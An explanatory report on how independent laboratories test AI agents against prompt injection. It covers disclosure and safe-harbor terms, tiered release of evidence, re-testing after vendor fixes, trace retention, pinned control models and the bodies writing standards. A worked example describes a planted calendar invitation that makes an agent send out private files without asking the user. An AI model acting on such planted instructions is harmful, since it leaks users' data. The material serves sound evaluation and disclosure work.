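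Developers' own policies suit people looking for single bugs better than testers measuring how often attacks succeed. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. One successful attack might be enough to prove that, but a comparison may involve running the same attack ten times on each of several agents. Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to coordinate the timing. OpenAI invites anyone to report vulnerabilities through its bounty program. It also has a network of outside testers, but it selects them and commissions their work, so membership is a poor basis for an independent comparison.

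### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish good-faith research done under agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in 2024. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue and waive terms of service that forbid the research. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and offer an appeal if it suspended one. Existing promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The proposal would remove that discretion. It could not protect researchers from criminal charges, because a company can't waive criminal law.

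The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a standard version of the legal promise on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers whom third parties pursue. This is real progress, but it leaves gaps for testers of agents:

- It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If one company supplies the model and another the harness, the tester needs both to agree.
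- The announced commitments don't include keeping accounts open. A closed account can end a comparison halfway through, even if nobody sues.
- Permission to look for flaws isn't necessarily permission to publish a comparison, which a licence may forbid separately.

HackerOne's guidance says that research done for extortion is not in good faith. A laboratory that sells private tests should therefore keep sales offers out of its flaw notices and never offer to delay a score in return for a contract.

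### What to release, and to whom

A laboratory can publish its scores without publishing its attacks. It can release its evidence in four tiers:

| Tier | Who receives it | What they can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, configurations and results as counts | Everyone | Whether the design supports the claims, and the arithmetic | That the runs happened and the judge was right |
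| A random sample of scenarios, with attacks that are already fixed or public | Everyone | Whether the tasks are realistic and the success rule is sensible | That the other scenarios are of similar quality |
| Full traces of an agent's runs | That agent's vendor, and the makers of any affected parts | Whether the setup was correct and each reported success was real | That the tester treated competitors the same way |
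| All traces and held-out attacks | A trusted reviewer | The counts, the judge's errors and the treatment of every vendor | Very little, though readers must trust the reviewer |

The laboratory should draw the sample at random, because a hand-picked sample may show only the laboratory's best work. If the sample includes an attack that still works, the laboratory can withhold that scenario until the deadline for the fix and state that it has done so. It should also check the first tier for details that could help attackers. For example, attackers could learn where to start from a line reporting that hidden text in calendar invitations beat one agent in 18 of 20 scenarios, so the laboratory might temporarily merge that line into a larger category.

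Keeping attacks secret makes a result harder to check. With only the first tier, a dishonest laboratory could invent its scores. But publishing every attack wouldn't make the test fully repeatable, because vendors would block the attacks and later runs would measure something else.

A laboratory can reduce how much readers must take on trust by publishing a hash of the file of held-out attacks before testing. When it later releases the file, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed, although the hash doesn't show that the laboratory used every attack in it. A reviewer can check this by comparing the file with the logs. Neither the laboratory nor a vendor should choose the reviewer alone, and the reviewer should publish how many runs they recounted and how often they disagreed. The secrecy should also have an end date, for example one year after the test. If a laboratory offers neither a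 reviewer nor an end date, its private results deserve much less weight.

### When a vendor fixes the product before publication

Suppose a laboratory tests three agents on 200 scenarios. For each scenario, it writes two attacks of the same kind and randomly picks one to use in March. The vendors then receive the March attacks, and the laboratory tests all three agents again in May.

| Invented attack success rates | March | May, attacks the vendors had received | May, attacks held back |
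|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Agent B | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| Agent C | 11% | 11% | 10% |

B's maker would like the report to show 2%. That figure is accurate, but it measures how well B resists attacks that its maker has already seen. On the held-back attacks, B still has the highest rate of the three. The fall from 20% to 14% may reflect a general improvement, but chance could explain a fall of that size in 200 scenarios.

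Reporting only the 20% would also be unfair, because B's customers no longer use the version tested in March. The report should give all three columns with dates and version details, and take the headline comparison from March, when no vendor had seen the attacks. Someone buying B now also needs the May figures. The March score is still useful to them as evidence of how B coped with attacks its maker hadn't prepared for, since the next attacker will probably use unfamiliar attacks too.

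The re-test has to be open to every vendor on the same terms. If only B's maker received the attacks and a second chance, B might overtake A just because its maker had better access. All three vendors should receive the attacks on the same day, have the same amount of time to respond and be re-tested in the same week. They may correct mistakes and comment publicly, but none may veto a score or postpone it by promising a fix. A vendor can reasonably ask the laboratory to hold back technical details a little longer, since readers don't need them to understand the score.

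### From discovery to final report

In February, the laboratory running the same test could publish its test plan, the hash of its attacks and the dates below.

- **1 March.** During the first scored runs, a planted calendar invitation makes agent B send out private files without asking the user. The laboratory repeats the attack 20 times on each agent. It works nine times on B, four times on C and never on A.
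- **5 March.** The laboratory finishes the scored runs on all three agents. It has delayed its flaw notice by four days so that a sudden fix can't affect some of the runs. If it had found signs that criminals were already using the attack, it would have sent the notice at once and accepted a less tidy comparison.
- **6 March.** All three vendors, the developers of the underlying models and the maker of the calendar tool receive the attack, the configurations and the counts. The notice sets a 90-day deadline of 4 June. A's maker receives it too, because 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.
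- **20 March.** Each vendor receives its own score, traces and the complete set of March attacks, and has two weeks to dispute errors. C's maker shows that a network fault spoiled one run. The laboratory repeats that run on C's March version, which C's maker has kept available, and the score stays at 11%.
- **10 April.** The laboratory publishes the method and the March scores. It mentions that it has reported a serious flaw, without describing the calendar invitation.
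- **11 to 15 May.** It re-tests all three agents with the March attacks and the ones it held back. It also runs the calendar attack and several rewordings 30 times each. B now resists them all. C's maker hasn't released a fix, and the attack still works.
- **4 June.** The final report contains the March and May scores, the vendors' comments and the reviewer's findings. It describes the calendar flaw, names C as still vulnerable and advises C's users to disconnect their calendars. The laboratory leaves out the exact text of the attack, which the reviewer has already confirmed.

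## Checking, repeating and updating a published test

Six months after a comparison of agents is published, nobody may be able to repeat it because the vendors have replaced the models. Anyone who doubts a score must then rely on the laboratory's records. Even a score that was accurate at the time of the test may be a poor guide for buyers to the agent now on sale.

### What a laboratory should keep

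In its June draft, AMTSO accepts that agent tests may be impossible to reproduce, so it asks testers to keep recordings and detailed logs. It also wants them to keep raw prompts, retrieved content, tool definitions and tool traces long enough for vendor review, disputes and independent checks, but it doesn't specify how long. A year after the score expires would be a reasonable minimum.

| Record | Contents | What another party can check |
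|---|---|---|
| Traces | Every request to the model, every response, and every tool call with its arguments and result | Whether the agent sent the files, and to whom |
| Environment image | A loadable copy of the mailbox, files, web pages, databases and tool servers as they were before the run | Whether the attack could have caused harm |
| Configuration record | Model, harness, settings, permissions and initial memory | Whether the laboratory tested what it named |
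| Judge record | The judge's version, instructions, exact input and verdict for each run, with any human labels | Whether the judge was right |
| Code | The attack program, scoring rules and analysis | Whether the results follow from the traces |
| Run list | Every run the laboratory started, including crashed, repeated and excluded ones | Whether any runs are missing |
| Hashes | One for every file, published with the report | Whether anyone changed a file afterward |

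The run list is easy to forget. A folder of 1,000 traces looks complete even if the laboratory started 1,040 runs and deleted 40.

A laboratory could invent a trace and then publish its hash, so a hash alone doesn't prove that the trace is real. With a hosted model, the laboratory can offer better proof by keeping the request identifier that many providers return with each response. A vendor that disputes a bad score can then look up the same request in its own logs, but it has to do so during the dispute period, before it deletes them.

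Storage cost is a weak reason to keep less data from each run. If a trace takes three megabytes, the traces from 10,000 runs take 30 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy shouldn't prevent testers from keeping traces either, because AMTSO tells them to use only synthetic or approved data.

### Whether the records are good enough

A laboratory can keep a lot of data and still lack the one item that a dispute depends on. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a score for this, called reconstructability. It covers eight properties of an agent's decision, including the actions the agent took, the permissions in force, what a monitor saw and whether someone could replay the decision. The score for each property is:

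r = required items of evidence present and linked to the decision ÷ all required items

For permissions, the log must record the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the authority that granted it. A log with only the first two would score 0.5. The overall score is the lowest score among the properties the claim depends on, so a thorough record of everything else can't make up for tool calls missing from the log.

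Solozobov's released software is simpler. It checks 12 fields, gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0, and takes the average. Solozobov tried it on four existing traces:

| Trace | Score |
|---|---|
| Public recording of a coding agent | 0.458 |
| Public recording of a web-research agent | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software, made with a mock model | 0.667 |
| Synthetic example with unusually full records | 0.833 |

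None of the four contained everything needed for a replay. Solozobov also compared two synthetic logs of the same billing conversation. Adding the exact model version, details of the scorer and monitor, and the recorded scores raised the result from 0.542 to 0.667.

Averaging the fields hides which ones are missing. A record with 11 perfect fields and no tool calls would average 0.92, although nobody could tell from it whether the agent sent the contracts. The software's list of serious gaps is more useful. The two public recordings have the same score, but the coding trace doesn't identify any scorer, while the web-research trace has a weaker record of messages and tool calls. The average is also slightly inflated, because two of the 12 fields can come from the person scoring or from the software itself. Without those two, the coding trace would score 0.35.

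Solozobov alone decided which evidence each property requires, ran no new models and had only four traces, so the figures can't describe agent tests in general. The metric measures whether evidence exists, not whether the reported result is correct, and it works better as a checklist than as a grade.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and looks closely at 22 that tested real attacks and released at least some of their materials. Sixteen of the 22 tested single agents, and seven tested a defense. The review lists attack materials for all 22 and code for 20, but evaluation scripts or configurations for only eight. Someone repeating one of the other 14 might have to guess how the original team scored a run.

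The 22 studies don't indicate how open the field is, because the review left out studies that released nothing. The reviewers also didn't establish that the released files still work. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues warn that repeating a test may depend on proprietary models, changing interfaces and outside services. They want researchers to release initial memory, environment snapshots and execution traces as well. Their four categories of released material don't include traces of the original runs, so it's unclear from the review how many teams published them.

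### Why a rerun gives a different number

Suppose a laboratory measured an attack success rate of 20% for an agent in March, repeats the test in September and gets 12%. The agent may have improved, but there are several other explanations:

- **Chance.** Two sets of runs differ even when nothing has changed.
- **A silent update.** The vendor has changed the model behind the same name.
- **A retired version.** The March model is gone, and the laboratory has tested its successor.
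- **A changed website or tool.** A page has moved the button that the attack relied on, or a new layout has broken the scoring, as happened in OSWorld.
- **A new safeguard.** The vendor has added a filter, which may recognise the attacks it received in March.
- **A different judge.** The company that hosts the judge has updated or retired that model as well.

A laboratory that kept its traces can remove the last of these by scoring the March and September runs with the same new judge, even though the old one no longer exists.

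Testers can use stored copies of web pages so that changes to websites don't affect reruns. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), goes further by excluding any outside data that a tester can't trace and reproduce. This makes reruns more consistent but leaves out the live web, where browser agents work. A laboratory could take its main score from stored pages and report a small live test separately.

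### Reference scenarios and a pinned control

To tell a changed agent from a changed test, a laboratory needs something that stays the same. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, is the best candidate because no vendor can update the laboratory's copy. A workable procedure is:

1. **Set aside 40 reference scenarios** from every class of attack, and serve all their content from stored copies.
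2. **Choose a control model and pin it.** Store the weights, the harness and the software that runs them, with hashes, on the laboratory's own machines. The control should fall for roughly half of the attacks, because a model that resists everything can't reveal that an attack has stopped working.
3. **Run the control and every agent** ten times on each reference scenario during the original test, and again every month.
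4. **Check the judge** each month on the same set of traces that people have already labelled.
5. **Compare the changes** before publishing anything.

The figures below are invented attack success rates.

| Agent, March to April | Control, March to April | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 11% | 50% → 48% | No detectable change |
| 10% → 17% | 50% → 51% | The agent or its safeguards got worse |
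| 10% → 3% | 50% → 49% | The agent improved, or its vendor blocked these attacks |
| 10% → 4% | 50% → 31% | The test itself changed |

In the last case, the laboratory has to find the fault and rerun that month's test. It shouldn't subtract the control's 19-point drop from the agent's score, because a broken page might have disabled attacks that had worked on the control but never on the agent.

How large a change must be to count as real depends on the number of runs. With 400 runs and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, chance alone can move the control by about 6 points between two dates, and an agent near 10% by about 3.5 points. Monthly checks need stricter limits because, over 12 checks at the usual 5% threshold, an agent that never changed would have up to a 46% chance of causing a false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 12 raises the limits to about 8.5 points for the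 control and 5 for the agent.

A control doesn't run in the vendor's harness, so it won't reveal that the agent has lost its connection to the mailbox. The laboratory still has to check that the agent finishes legitimate tasks. After the first month, the vendor also has the reference attacks, so if an agent suddenly looks better, the laboratory should try some unused attacks of the same kinds before it announces an improvement.

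For now, each laboratory would have to build its own reference set. In its June draft, AMTSO left for future work the question of whether it can safely publish standard attacks, synthetic data and reference environments.

### When a score expires

Reports rarely give an expiry date, although a score for last year's agent can stay on a vendor's website indefinitely. A laboratory could announce in its test plan that a score expires on the earliest of these events:

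- The vendor retires the tested version or replaces it as the default.
- The vendor changes the default permissions or safeguards.
- A monthly check finds a change beyond the limit, and a second set of runs confirms it.
- Somebody publishes an attack that repeatedly beats the tested configuration and belongs to a class the test left out.
- Six months have passed since the last scored run.

The six-month period is a judgement, and a shorter one may suit products that change fastest. GPT-6.2 Astra is already out, so even a recent score for GPT-6 Astra describes the older model.

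An expired score should stay online with its dates, because deleting it would hide how an agent has changed. But rankings shouldn't list it beside current scores, and the licence for quoting results should prohibit vendors from advertising it as current. If the laboratory corrects a mistake, it should publish the new figure next to the old one and explain the difference.

### Two institutes test the same models

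Repeating a test gives stronger evidence when a separate team does it, because a laboratory that repeats its own test will also repeat its own blind spots. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a rare direct attempt at this by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. An earlier joint exercise by an international network of such institutes had suggested that agents struggle with sensitive data even during ordinary work, so the two institutes tested agents on tasks that contained no attacks.

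Each institute designed six scenarios. In one, an agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it reads include a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing that company. Both institutes ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each, with the same scoring criteria, but each built its own test software and tool environment. For example, Singapore's simulated user talked with the agent directly, while in Korea's version the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question.

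The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Scenarios and model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's scenarios, model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's scenarios, model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
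| Korea's scenarios, model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of scores are within 5 points of each other, and both institutes put the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. Baek, Noh and colleagues still reasonably stress how hard the scores were to reproduce. Part of the remaining gap arises because Singapore excluded 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that reached its step limit, while Korea excluded none. If those 17 count as failures, Singapore's figures for Korea's scenarios become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 points of Korea's.

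The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios. Its 23-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 41 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The institutes judged B safe in nearly every run, with 60 of 60 in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but B did the task correctly 35 times in Singapore and 21 in Korea. The change of test software therefore moved B from first of the three models in Singapore's runs to last in Korea's on correctness alone, while leaving another ranking unchanged.

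The two sets of results weren't fully independent, because both institutes used the same fourth model as the judge and the simulated user. If the judge misread a certain kind of email, it probably did so for both institutes. The study also had only 12 scenarios and no attacker. Two laboratories that each wrote their own adaptive attacks would probably agree less.

The institutes recorded how often an agent failed to reach the step where it could have leaked something. For model C on Korea's scenarios, this affected 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's. Without these figures, a reader might mistake model C's failure to reach that step for caution.

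### Interlaboratory comparisons and accreditation

Chemistry laboratories have a routine version of this exercise, called an interlaboratory comparison. An organiser sends them all identical samples, for example of water containing a little lead, and each laboratory reports its measurement. A common score is:

z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a laboratory with a z below −3 or above 3 has to look for a fault. Suppose several laboratories test a pinned open-weight agent, the agreed attack success rate is 10%, and the allowed standard deviation is 2 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 17% has a z of 3.5. With only two laboratories, as in the Singapore and Korea study, readers cannot tell from the scores which one is the outlier.

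A pinned agent makes a good sample because every laboratory can receive identical files. The two institutes reached all three models, including the open-weight one, through online interfaces, so they couldn't rule out small differences in the models themselves.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it, checking for impartiality, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty and records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. They also expect a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers only specified methods, so a laboratory accredited for malware tests couldn't claim accreditation for prompt injection tests.

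Accreditation assesses a laboratory's competence, while an AMTSO compliance check covers only the conduct of one test. An accreditation assessor could ask how staff confirm that a product's protection is switched on, which would have been useful before NSS Labs tested CrowdStrike's Falcon. Neither scheme guarantees that a particular score is right.

Accreditation suits the fixed part of an agent test much better than the adaptive part, where two careful laboratories can report very different attack success rates because one has better attackers. An accreditation body could use the pinned control to check that skill, for example by requiring a laboratory's attackers to beat it in 80% of the reference scenarios within 100 tries. If they manage only 40%, the laboratory's low attack success rates for other agents deserve less trust.

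### Who writes the rules now

No organisation has authority over agent-security tests in general. Several have written guidance or proposals, with very different standing.

AMTSO has moved fastest, taking 11 weeks to go from its June draft to adopted guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary. AMTSO's compliance checks apply to its older protocol for running a test, and it can't make anyone follow either document.

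CAISI is part of NIST, and its guidance on agent security is voluntary. In March, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI developers, wrote to CAISI to encourage that work. The Forum called prompt injection an unsolved weakness and asked CAISI to develop rigorous evaluations of agents, including repeatable ways to measure their resistance to it. Developers have an interest in how the government measures their models, but the request is sensible, and a public method would be easier to trust than one they wrote themselves.

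The proposal by Han and colleagues has the least standing, although its connection to the IETF may impress a buyer. Its four authors work for China Mobile. They addressed it to an IETF working group on benchmarking, but its name shows that it is an individual submission that the group hasn't adopted. The July version expires on 6 January 2027 unless somebody replaces it, and its status note says that people may cite it only as "work in progress". A vendor that advertised a test "to the IETF standard" would be misleading its customers.

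Han and colleagues define 55 measures, including resistance to hidden instructions in web pages, bias, log retention and the right to delete data. Each is a pass rate, the number of test cases passed divided by the total. The formula doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed, so two laboratories' figures may not be comparable. A case in which the agent doesn't respond in time counts as a failure, so an agent that freezes when it reads a planted email would look as insecure as one that sends out the contracts.

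NSS Labs, whose lawsuits with CrowdStrike and AMTSO ended in 2019, has written a method for testing products that protect AI systems. NSS Labs (2026) announced it in April and took comments until 15 May. The method has eight parts, including prompt injection, data theft and agents' use of tools. NSS promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations, though close variations of one attack add little information. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which is a good way to keep them from tuning their products to the test.

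The AI Evaluator Forum represents organisations that evaluate AI models. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It therefore covers the relationship between tester and developer more than how to count a successful attack.

| Body | Subject of its work | Who takes part | Status | Power over testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
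| AMTSO | Products that protect agents | Security vendors and testers | Guidelines adopted in September 2026 | Can refuse to confirm compliance with its protocol |
| NIST and CAISI | Measurement and security of AI | US government | Voluntary guidance | None over private testers |
| IETF proposal by Han and colleagues | Whole agents | Four China Mobile employees | Individual draft | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety and security of leading AI models | AI developers | Advice and shared practices | None |
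| AI Evaluator Forum | Conditions for outside evaluations | Evaluation organisations | Voluntary standard | None over testers that don't adopt it |
| NSS Labs | Products that protect AI systems | One testing company, with outside comments | Its own method | Controls only its own tests |

### Cisco's proposal for continuous testing

Most of these documents treat a test as a one-time event. On 1 December 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, proposed continuous independent assurance instead. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) argues that AI agents have made it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so defenders have less time to react. Independent testers could check how products perform in realistic customer environments, whether fixes work and how quickly a product contains an attack. The proposal combines adaptive attacks with evidence that others can reproduce.

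Talos also reports that Microsoft's monthly security releases covered 975 vulnerabilities in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. An annual test of a product that changes with each monthly release would be out of date for most of the year.

Cisco sells security products that laboratories test, so it has an interest in how testing develops. Continuous testing could favor large vendors, which can afford staff to study results and answer disputes every month. It also gives every vendor a steady supply of attacks to learn from, so a product could become very good at stopping the laboratory's style of attack without getting much safer. The laboratory would need new attacks for each round, which are the expensive part of testing.

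Liles acknowledges that evidence is missing and calls for research into what works and what it costs to sustain. A cheaper compromise is to run the reference scenarios monthly and a full test with new attacks twice a year, or sooner if a score expires.

### Vendors' influence and the lack of rules

Vendors have influence over AMTSO. Of the 14 people who contributed to the June draft, four work for the security company Gen Digital or its subsidiary Avira. Yet vendors lose points under some of the draft's rules, such as those on model refusals and late alerts.

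One rule does favor vendors. According to AMTSO, a product that doesn't claim to inspect images shouldn't lose marks for missing an attack hidden in one. NSS Labs similarly tests each product on the features its vendor has publicly documented. Both rules let a vendor avoid a bad mark by claiming less. This is fair to specialised products, but a buyer could lose secrets to an image like the one in the Ghostcommit attack whether or not the vendor promised protection. Reports should therefore print "not covered" as prominently as a failure.

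The evidence that careless or undisclosed methods do harm is better. NSS published a wrong score for Falcon, Cylance gave a customer harmless files that it presented as malware, and Qihoo submitted software with settings that its customers didn't have. Rules on configuration, sample checks and disclosure address all three problems. The claim that AMTSO's rules let weak products score well remains unproven, because the antitrust suit ended before any court examined the evidence. Given this evidence, a buyer should prefer a test that follows AMTSO's rules to one that follows none, but shouldn't dismiss an outsider who publishes enough evidence for others to check.

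Vendors can also influence testers by choosing which tests to join. In September 2026 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were among the companies that joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British laboratory SE Labs. Poireault (2026) reported the move in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, when the long-running evaluations by the non-profit MITRE were facing changes. Vendors can have good reasons to switch, such as a better method. But a programme that depends on famous participants has a reason to please them, so laboratories should publish which vendors joined or left each round, along with the last scores of those that left.
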